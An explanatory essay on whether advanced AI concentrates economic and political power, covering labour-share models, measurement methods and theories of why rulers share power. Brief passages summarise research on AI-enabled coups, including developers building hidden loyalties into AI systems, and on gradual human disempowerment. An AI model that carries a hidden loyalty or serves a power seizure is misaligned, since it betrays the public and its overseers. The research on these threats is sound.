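# Does advanced AI concentrate power? The evidence on capital owners, AI companies and states

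## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Many economists and AI researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to concentrate power by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, and political control from the public to a few companies and governments. They use "advanced AI" to mean systems that could do most of the work people are now paid to do, at lower cost. Others expect AI to be cheap and widely available, giving small firms, poor countries and ordinary citizens abilities that once took a large staff. Much of the disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet, so it is hard to settle with data.

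Power is already uneven, though nobody holds most of it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion and counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no company's revenue equals even 1% of world GDP. Walmart had the largest revenue when Hadshar made the comparison, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the $110 trillion world GDP. This overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it bought, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Anyone who says that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions is predicting a very large change.

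### What power means here

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get what one wants even when others resist. For AI, it helps to distinguish economic power from political power. Economic power is command over income, assets and inputs that other people need. A billionaire has it, and so does the only maker of a machine that every chip factory must buy. Political power is the ability to decide what a state does, or to block it. Someone can have a lot of political power with little economic power, as a secret police chief on a modest salary does.

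The usual economic measure is the labour share, the part of an economy's or industry's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of firms, machines, buildings, land and intellectual property. Suppose an economy earns 100 and workers get 60 of it. AI then doubles income to 200, and workers get 80. Their pay has risen by a third, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 40%. In a debate about power, the fall in the share matters more than the rise in pay, though the reverse is true in a debate about poverty.

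The three narrow groups that might gain power are capital owners (people who receive a large part of their income from assets rather than work), the leading AI companies, and heads of government together with their security services. Their interests clash, so "AI concentrates power" can be true of one group and false of another in the same year. If AI companies undercut each other on price, they lose profits to their suppliers and customers, but the money stays with capital owners. If a government takes control of an AI company, the state gains the power that the company loses.

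### The chain of links, and the rival chain

The claim is a chain of steps. AI takes over tasks that firms now pay people to do, and income that used to be wages goes to capital. Few people own the capital that matters for AI, so few people receive this income. The owners turn their wealth into political influence, for instance through donations and lobbying. Meanwhile, states need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and so lose a selfish reason to keep their people healthy and content (some writers compare this with governments that live off oil). Finally, the institutions that could correct this, such as elections, courts, taxation and competition law, fail to do so.

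Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Machines could do most of the work while broadly held pension funds own the machines. Wealth could pile up while strict campaign finance rules keep it out of politics. If each of the six links has a four in five chance of holding, and they are independent, the whole chain has about a one in four chance. That estimate is probably too low, since the links reinforce each other and a ruler with a loyal automated army could skip several of them. But it shows why even good evidence for one link is not evidence for the conclusion.

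In the rival chain, many developers compete, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Prices fall towards the cost of running the models, so users keep most of the gain, and it spreads because there are so many of them. Hadshar takes this possibility seriously. She notes that the cost of reaching the frontier could shift away from expensive training runs and let more companies in, that competition could put smarter and smarter models in consumers' hands, and that AI could make direct democracy more practical.

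The 80,000 Hours profile estimates that employers worldwide spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world GDP. A company with a monopoly on AI that replaced this labour could charge close to that sum, but a hundred suppliers competing with each other could not.

Cheap AI addresses only part of the claim, though. It stops the developers from keeping all the income, but it doesn't help a worker whose job the model can do. The cheaper the model, the lower the wage that worker must accept to compete with it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use and benefits across people, firms and countries, and AI's use can spread widely without the income from it doing the same.

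### How the claim's holders put it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people would gradually lose influence over economies and governments as AI replaces human labour and thinking. In their account, people keep these systems roughly in line with their interests partly by deliberately choosing how to vote and what to buy. People also have influence without intending to, because firms and states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers and so have to keep them reasonably willing. AI weakens both kinds of influence, and this can happen without anyone planning it, through steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and the process could become effectively irreversible.

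Kulveit and colleagues fear that, in the extreme case, humanity as a whole, including the rich, could lose its influence to systems that AI runs. This differs from rule by a few people, and Hadshar's profile covers only cases in which some people still hold power at the end. The mechanism is largely the same, and evidence about whether states and firms still need people is relevant to both worries.

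In the seizure version, particular people take power deliberately, and it happens faster. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going, but that AI that surpassed top human experts in the relevant fields could remove this dependence. A leader might replace staff with systems loyal to one person, a developer might build in hidden loyalties, or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that established democracies are not immune. Their proposed remedies include rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of the best systems. This version doesn't require the labour share to fall first, so income statistics are close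 to useless for testing it.

The 80,000 Hours profile combines the two and adds another route, in which secrecy, biased AI advice or sheer speed makes it harder for people to understand what is happening. Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and thinks extreme concentration is far from guaranteed, but likely enough to worry about. She also lists ways the argument could fail: AI's abilities might level off, automated AI research might not give any developer a lasting lead, ordinary regulation might redistribute the gains, and rulers might not trust AI enough to rely on it.

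These texts are not independent, so their agreement should carry less weight than the same agreement among unconnected writers. Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote the coup paper, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on theirs. By the profile's count, only a few dozen people work on the risk.

The last link, the failure of correction, gets the least argument. Stead and Hobbs build it into their definition, calling power concentration extreme only if it becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available remedies fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the slow version does not explain this. In his reading, Kulveit and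 colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, mobilisation and reversals.

Hadshar replies that opposition needs leverage. Once machines do all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold, so strikes stop hurting. This is convincing about the end of the process but much less so about the years before it, when strikes would still hurt and many angry voters would have time to organise. The outcome depends a lot on whether people notice and act during those years.

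### What to measure

Each link has something one can observe, and the two sides expect different readings.

| Link | What to measure | If power concentrates | If power spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces labour | Jobs and pay in work AI can do, compared with other work | Both fall, and displaced workers end up in worse-paid jobs | Workers get more done with AI, or move to new tasks at similar pay |
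| Income moves to capital | Labour share | Falls further as AI use grows | Stays within its past range |
| Few people own AI-related capital | Wealth shares of the richest; market concentration; price and lag of open-weight models | Top shares rise, few firms dominate, open models fall behind | New suppliers enter, prices drop, open models keep up |
| Wealth buys influence | Policy responsiveness: how closely laws follow the wishes of each income group | Laws follow the rich more closely where they and the majority disagree | No such shift |
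| States need fewer people | Share of revenue from taxes on work; numbers of soldiers and officials | Both fall, and spending on the public follows | Governments still depend on a working population |
| Institutions fail to correct this | Democracy indices, which score countries on elections, courts and press freedom; new tax and competition laws | Scores fall and new laws have little effect | Scores hold and legislatures redistribute the gains |

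Several of these measures are hard to define precisely, but market concentration, meaning how much of a market's sales or capacity its few largest firms hold, has a standard index. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopolist gives 10,000, and US agencies call markets above 1,800 highly concentrated.

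The answer for AI depends heavily on which market one measures. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates scores of about 1,150 for the use of leading models and 1,410 for cloud platforms, both below the threshold. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score the full 10,000, which means a monopoly. A high score does not prove market power, as Akimitsu acknowledges, since a firm can also grow large by being better than its rivals. But he argues that his upstream figures reflect real bottlenecks because buyers there have few or no substitutes.

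The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones has a different problem as a measure, because its meaning depends on how fast AI improves. A six-month lag means little if progress is slow, but it could be an enormous gap in ability if AI research becomes automated and progress speeds up sharply.

Democracy indices may be the weakest of these measures. According to Qureshi's introduction to a podcast interview with Hadshar, she expects that elections, law and the threat of strikes could survive on paper but stop having much effect. An index that scores whether a country holds free elections would miss that change. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of the power that AI companies and other actors have over the AI industry itself. This might help, but it is only a proposal and has no long data series.

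### Comparing two groups

A measure can change for many reasons, so researchers need a way to isolate AI's effect. They often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group exposed to something with the change in a less exposed group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular design of its type in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*.

*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with Card and Krueger's classic 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in both states in February and again in November. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's removes the effect of anything that hit both states alike. A before-and-after comparison in New Jersey alone would have mixed those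 effects with the effect of the new wage.

The same logic applies to AI and jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Employment among these workers fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, a difference of 21 percentage points. The gap in the title is 19%, because 100 exposed jobs became 89, which is 19% below the 110 there would have been if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones.

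The method depends on the assumption, stated in *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022), that the exposed and unexposed groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together before the exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that some of their groups had begun to diverge before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap shrinks once they account for education. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

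The method also has a limit that better data will not remove. It measures one group against another, so it cancels out any effect AI has on both. If AI lowered everyone's wages by 5%, the measured difference would be zero. And if workers who lose exposed jobs take unexposed ones, the comparison group grows because of AI and the measured gap is too large. This limit matters most for the links about national income and political systems, because AI reaches a whole country at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

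### Why today's trend cannot settle it

Fortune (2026) reported in September that the US labour share had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The fall is consistent with the claim, but the article attributed the productivity behind it to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending, not to AI. A second Fortune (2026) article, drawing on a report by Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley, traced the second-quarter jump in company profits to firms' power to raise prices. Both explanations may be wrong, but the labour share would fall whether AI or these other causes were responsible, so the fall does little to show which it was.

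Even if someone showed that AI caused the fall, that would only establish what present systems do, and the claim is about much more capable ones. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* uses scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh to show how much the effects of the two can differ. In one scenario, the tasks an economy needs have no upper limit of complexity, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. In another, there is a limit, AI eventually reaches it, and the human share collapses. The only chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues draws on the collapse scenario, and it shows wages rising before they fall. Healthy wage growth in the early years could therefore occur in either scenario, so it would not tell an economist which one was under way.

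Dependence on people can also end abruptly. A government that has automated nine tenths of its army still has to worry about whether the remaining tenth will obey, until it automates that tenth too. Its need for consent might barely change for years and then vanish, so the lack of change so far is weak evidence that the need will last.

But a claim that no present evidence can count against is not worth much either, so it is reasonable to ask its holders to predict the intermediate effects as well as the final outcome. If AI replaces labour, the effects should grow as systems improve and their use spreads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers did widen, from 15% to 19% in about a year. If the gap had closed while the models got better, that would have been modest evidence against the claim, since the gap concerns one age group and only the first link of the chain.

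## Economic models of how AI divides income between workers and owners

In 1821 the economist David Ricardo changed his mind and wrote that replacing workers with machines was often very harmful to them. Krugman calls what Ricardo had in mind "capital-biased technological change", which raises the demand for capital and lowers the demand for labour. Economists now study this possibility with mathematical models. These can show what someone has to assume to conclude that AI will move income to owners, though they can't show what AI will do.

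### The elasticity of substitution

The usual starting point is a formula for output that Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write as:

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K the capital stock, L hours of work, A overall productivity and α the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. The formula is called a "constant-elasticity production function" because σ is constant. If σ is 2 and wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 20% more capital per worker.

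In a competitive market, capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them adds to output. Differentiating the formula gives a return on capital of αA^ρ(Y/K)^(1 − ρ) and a wage of (1 − α)A^ρ(Y/L)^(1 − ρ). Multiplying the return by K and the wage by L gives the total income of owners and workers. Dividing owners' income by workers' income leaves:

capital share ÷ labour share = [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

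The exponent has the same sign as σ − 1, so more capital per worker raises the capital share when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate the second case with hammers. A third hammer adds little because people have only two hands, so as hammers multiply, the income from each one falls faster than their number grows.

Suppose owners start with 40% of income, which makes the ratio of shares 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With σ = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio grows by the square root of 10, about 3.16, and reaches 2.1. That is a capital share of 68%. The same calculation for other values of σ, with productivity unchanged, gives:

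| σ | Capital share after the rise | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 2.2 times as high | 2.6 times as high |
| 1.25 | 51% | 2.9 times as high | 2.3 times as high |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

The wage rises in every row, even at σ = 2, where the labour share drops from 60% to 32%. In this formula, more capital raises the wage at any finite σ. A model in which AI makes workers poorer therefore needs another input or a change in the technology.

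### When the wage falls as well

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI capital as a separate input from physical capital, meaning buildings and ordinary machines. AI competes with labour, with an elasticity of substitution σ, and both work alongside physical capital. More AI lowers labour's share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, which is about 3.03 if that share is 33%.

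When the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (σ) is between 1 and 3.03, more AI capital raises wages but also increases owners' share of income. With σ = 2, Yango calculates that 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so labour's share of income falls by about 1% of its value.

The upper threshold is less firm than the lower one because Yango calculates it with physical capital and working hours held fixed. If investors responded to AI by adding buildings and ordinary machines until the return on them was back at its old level, the wage would rise at any finite σ. Whether pay falls therefore depends partly on how fast investors can add this other capital.

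### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 task model describes the change in technology directly. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. If there are ten tasks that each take a tenth of all spending, and people do six of them, the labour share is 60%.

If a machine takes over one of the six tasks that people do, workers move into the remaining five and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. This task displacement by itself pushes wages down. But the machine is also cheaper, so output grows and firms want more of the five tasks that people still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. Because workers now get a smaller share, output has to grow by 20% to keep the average wage where it was. If the machine is only slightly cheaper, output won't grow that much and wages fall,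 a case they call "so-so" automation. In their model, such a machine is worse for workers than a much cheaper one that takes over the same task.

In the last part of the model, firms keep inventing new tasks, such as repairing computers, which people usually do at first because no machine can. If a new task replaces one that machines used to do, people have six tasks again and the labour share returns to 60%. Automation can therefore continue for centuries without driving the labour share to zero, as long as firms keep inventing new tasks. This pattern would break if an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person can.

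Autor and Kausik try to measure whether the productivity effect has been large enough to outweigh displacement. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour, so pay can rise while the share falls if output per hour grows proportionally more. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. Using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from 1995 onwards, they estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve. Further automation should therefore raise average wages while lowering the labour share. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage, and they attribute about 16% of real wage growth since 1954 to the falling share.

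This is the best-developed argument that a falling labour share is good for pay, but there are reasons to be cautious about its numbers. Autor and Kausik warn that if the share fell because firms gained market power, wages would fall too, with no offsetting gain in output. Also, the gain from shifting work to capital in their formula depends on the logarithm of capital per hour, which is about 5 if capital is measured in dollars and negative if it is measured in thousands of dollars. The choice of units could change the size of the estimated effect, or even its sign, so their estimate for the United States is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

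An average wage can also hide gains for some workers and losses for others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who build AI, and others, such as doctors and teachers, who benefit from using it. In its model, as AI improves, the pay of replaceable workers falls outright, the pay of AI builders grows faster than GDP, and everyone else's pay grows in line with GDP. A monopoly over AI slows these changes because the monopolist charges more and sells less.

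In the competitive version of their model, no income moves to capital, because people build AI using only labour. Inequality grows among workers instead. The labour-only assumption fits poorly with an industry that spends heavily on chips and data centres, but the result shows how much of the shift to owners in the other models comes from treating AI as something that people own and accumulate.

### If AI can do nearly everything

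Nottingham's comparison of bounded and unbounded task complexity comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, automation lowers wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, while new capital raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough and people always have more complex tasks to move on to.

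In their simulations, wages collapse sooner when automation is faster. In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero in 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy ends up growing 18% a year. In the aggressive scenario, automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In both scenarios, wages collapse before automation is complete because too few human-only tasks remain to keep everyone busy. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, for what a machine would cost, and competition lowers everyone else's pay to the same level.

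In another scenario, a burst of automation slows down before it reaches every task. Wages collapse at first, as in the aggressive scenario, but recover as capital keeps accumulating and labour becomes scarce again. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages can therefore fall even if full automation never arrives. A wage collapse would not prove that human labour had permanently lost its value.

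Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work at some finite cost, and that compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing (producing energy, for instance), from supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality, which doesn't. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

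Y = A(Q + H)

In this model, people and machines multiply each other's output before AGI, but afterwards their outputs only add together. A worker then earns the value of the compute needed to replace them, however rich the economy becomes. If Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute needed to reproduce everything people do, the labour share is H/(Q + H). That share is 50% when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H, but the wage is the same in both cases. Supplementary work doesn't pay more, because firms would automate any work that paid more than the cost of automating it.

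Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. In his thought experiment, workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Individual workers can still lose badly, especially if new algorithms suddenly automate whole occupations while compute is plentiful.

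This differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because Restrepo's workers initially produce everything with labour alone, whereas Korinek and Suh's already depend on capital and can lose it to automated tasks. A real zone without AI would also need land, energy and machines. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such inputs stay scarce, although he expects AI to expand their supply. His guarantee about wages therefore looks much weaker than his result that labour's share of income falls, which requires only that compute keeps growing and that people's work has a finite replacement cost.

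### From a high capital share to a few owners

None of this shows how many people receive the capital income. Trammell and Patel argue that fewer and fewer people would receive it. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital accumulation used to lower returns and raise wages, which limited inequality. They argue that this would stop after full automation.

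Small differences in growth rates would then compound. After a century, a fortune growing 7% a year is 6.6 times as large as one that started equal and grew 5% a year. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest value on record for a country is 0.63. If saving rates and returns differed, inequality would keep rising. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because those countries have grown quickly by using imported machines to make their labour much more productive.

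So besides a high σ, the argument depends on lasting differences in saving or returns, heirs who don't squander their fortunes, and governments that fail to redistribute. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this, and think democracies could redistribute if they kept control of the state.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He points out that capital's share can rise without approaching 100%. Labour's share vanishes only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if σ is above 1 and capital grows without limit relative to labour. Such growth requires the return on capital to stay above the return savers demand plus depreciation (the value that machines lose each year), however much capital already exists.

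The constant-elasticity formula shows how demanding this is. When σ is above 1, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but only to a floor of Aα^(σ/(σ − 1)). With σ = 2, a starting capital share of 40% and a capital stock worth three years of output, the return starts at 13.3% a year and can't fall below 5.3%. If depreciation is 5% and savers want 3% after depreciation, they stop adding capital when the return reaches 8%. Capital per worker is then nine times its starting level, and the capital share has risen from 40% to 67%, leaving workers a third of income.

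Better technology could reverse this result. If AI made capital twice as productive, the floor would rise to 10.7%, above the 8% that investors need, and the capital share would climb towards 100%. But rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete, according to Albrecht. He considers depreciation of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, which would raise the required return to 33%. Capital in the example would then have to become more than six times as productive for its share to approach 100%. The limiting case that Trammell and Patel describe is possible, but it doesn't follow from easy substitution alone.

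They also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because investors can move their money. They calculate that at an interest rate of 100%, an investor who put all new investment in the lower-tax of two countries would have twice as much capital there within a year. Albrecht replies that even with coordination, savers can respond to the tax by consuming more and investing less. Firms would then have less capital per worker, and wages would fall. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, but accept slower growth in order to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, when people still live largely on wages, and weak once wages have almost disappeared.

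Albrecht mentions the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion of taxing consumption or land instead. Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving land abroad or producing less of it. Trammell and Patel answer that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which caps what such a tax can raise, though they expect that share to rise if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the planet. Scarce land would also stop machines from multiplying without limit, but this wouldn't help workers much, because the income would go to landowners and still count as part of the capital share. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid discouraging saving. It would redistribute income but still let ownership concentrate, and ownership matters more than income if the worry is about power.

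### Tasks that stay scarce

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach almost the opposite conclusion by assuming that tasks are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Every task is then a "weak link", meaning that an endless supply of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. Even infinite productivity in tasks that now account for a third of GDP, which is roughly the share they guess for half of all labour, would raise output by less than 20%.

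In this model, the capital share, meaning owners' share of income, falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks become so cheap, and rises when machines take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated nothing further after 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the capital share of private business would have dropped to almost zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42%.

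In the long run, capital's share of income depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, the share rises to 100%. If people permanently keep even 3% of tasks, it falls to zero, because those tasks limit how much the others can add to output, and their price soars. If the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 36%. In the version of the model that continues historical trends, economic growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. In a version where all machines improve as fast as computers have, full automation makes income infinite before 2060.

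Those dates are sensitive to the automation estimates behind them. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate when firms automated them. Halving the resulting automation rate removes nearly all of the estimated gap between machine and human improvement in private business. The point about the last tasks doesn't rely on these estimates, but it does require that consumers and firms can neither do without the human tasks nor find close substitutes for them. Restrepo would class much of the work people might keep as supplementary, in which case it would not hold back growth and its price would not soar. His disagreement with the case in which people keep 3% is about whether the economy needs the tasks they keep.

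### What is known about σ

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) are below 1. Yango cites Chirinko's survey, which centres on 0.4 to 0.6, and Oberfield and Raval's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7. Karabarbounis and Neiman, who used a high elasticity to explain the falling labour share, estimated only about 1.3. Autor and Kausik get 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supports the view that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. With σ below 1, accumulating more capital would by itself raise the labour share.

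But economists based these estimates on capital such as tractors, office buildings and machine tools, almost all of which needs someone to operate or use it. That need kept σ low, and AI that can operate itself removes it, so Trammell and Patel can accept the historical estimates and still expect σ to exceed 1 in future. Yango, who assumes a σ of 2, acknowledges that direct estimates for AI and labour are scarce.

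Jones and Tonetti show that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is higher when firms can change which tasks they automate than when that set is fixed. A study that follows firms for a few years, while the available machines stay much the same, may therefore miss most of the substitution that happens when a new technology lets firms automate many more tasks. Past data also cover a limited range of capital per worker, and a formula that fits well over one doubling of capital per worker may not hold over the next ten doublings.

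The share of income that goes to computers offers a rough check on whether the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of value added in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. That is what one would expect if the elasticity is below 1. If AI has raised it above 1, the share should now rise as compute gets cheaper, though an investment boom or high profits at chip makers could also raise the share temporarily.

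## Political models of when the powerful need other people

Trammell and Patel think democracies could redistribute AI's gains if they kept control of the state. That leaves open whether most people would keep a say in government once nobody needed their work. Economists and political scientists have several models of why rulers share money and power with other people. In most of them, rulers share because they need those people's work or support, or fear them.

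### Why elites gave up the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who controlled Western parliaments gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution and because the poor would not have believed a promise of money later.

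In their model, the poor make up a fraction λ of the population. Each poor person owns capital h^p, which includes skills and land as well as machines, and the whole society owns H. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys some of the capital and leaves only a fraction μ for the poor to divide. Revolt beats doing nothing when:

μH/λ > h^p

A poor person gains from a revolt only if their share of the surviving capital would be larger than what they own now. If the poor are 80% of the population and own 30% of the capital, they gain whenever more than 30% of the capital would survive.

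The threat of revolt comes and goes, because at times the poor are too disorganised to revolt, which the model represents by setting μ to zero. When a revolt threatens, the rich can offer transfers, but everyone knows the transfers will stop once the danger has passed. If threats are rare, that offer is worth too little to prevent the revolt. The vote is worth more, because it lets the poor majority set taxes in quiet years too. If threats are frequent, the rich can keep control and make transfers each time. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state while Britain and France got wider voting rights. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) records that they later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the general reasoning is safer to rely on than the exact threshold between rare and frequent threats.

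Suppose AI removes the threat of revolt because machines do the work that strikers would stop and guard the buildings that rebels would storm. Then μ is always zero, and in the model the rich never pay transfers or extend the vote. But AI would also change the other side of the inequality, the poor's share of capital. Skills count as capital, so if AI makes them nearly worthless and the poor's share drops from 30% to 5%, the poor gain from a revolt if more than 5% of capital would survive it. Data centres may also be easier to seize than skills, which rebels can't take from their owners. The risk of revolt would be highest if wages collapsed while the army was still human, so a ruler who foresaw this would want to automate the army before wages collapsed.

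Historians and economists disagree about how well the commitment model fits the past. In its favour, the British prime minister Earl Grey said in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", and riots in Hyde Park came a year before the reform of 1867. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret Grey. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) examines 270 moves towards democracy since 1800 and finds unrest before most of them, but the evidence fits the model in only about 5%. In about three quarters, rulers lost control partly through their own mistakes, such as calling elections they then lost. If democracy usually comes about this way, AI could protect autocrats simply by giving them better advice, regardless of its effect on workers' bargaining power.

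The model also implies that wider voting rights should reduce inequality, but *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found no uniform fall. It also implies that rulers should stop making concessions if AI makes revolt hopeless. Autocracies that kept extending rights or transfers under those conditions would be evidence against the model.

### Whose support a ruler needs

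Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single group, but a ruler can often buy the loyalty of some and ignore the rest. Selectorate theory models this possibility. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The larger the coalition, the more the leader relies on policies that benefit everyone.

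The University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give a simple numerical version. In it, a country has 1,000 people, all in the selectorate, and a budget of 2,000. Clean water for everyone costs 300 and is worth 1 to each person. The ruler can also give money to supporters, and keeps whatever is left. A challenger would provide water and divide the remaining 1,700 among new supporters, but nobody knows who they would be. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the challenger's offer is worth 1 + 1.7 = 2.7 per person, so the ruler has to give each essential supporter slightly more than that.

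| Supporters needed | Clean water? | Ruler spends | Ruler keeps | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | 1,150 | 850 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 100 | No | 270 | 1,730 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 10 | No | 27 | 1,973 | 2.7 | 0 |

With 500 supporters, replacing the water supply with cash would cost the ruler 500, so the water is cheaper. With 100 supporters, it would cost only 100, so cash is cheaper. A ruler who replaces police and clerks with machines needs fewer supporters, and ends the water supply once the coalition drops below 300, even though the water costs no more than before and people value it just as much.

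Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain that members of a ruler's coalition usually oppose a purge because they can't be sure of surviving it, even though those who remain lose nothing. Saddam Hussein avoided this opposition in 1979 by reading out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time at a party meeting. Those still in the room at the end cheered. If a ruler asked generals to approve an automated army, they would have good reason to refuse, since it could replace them too.

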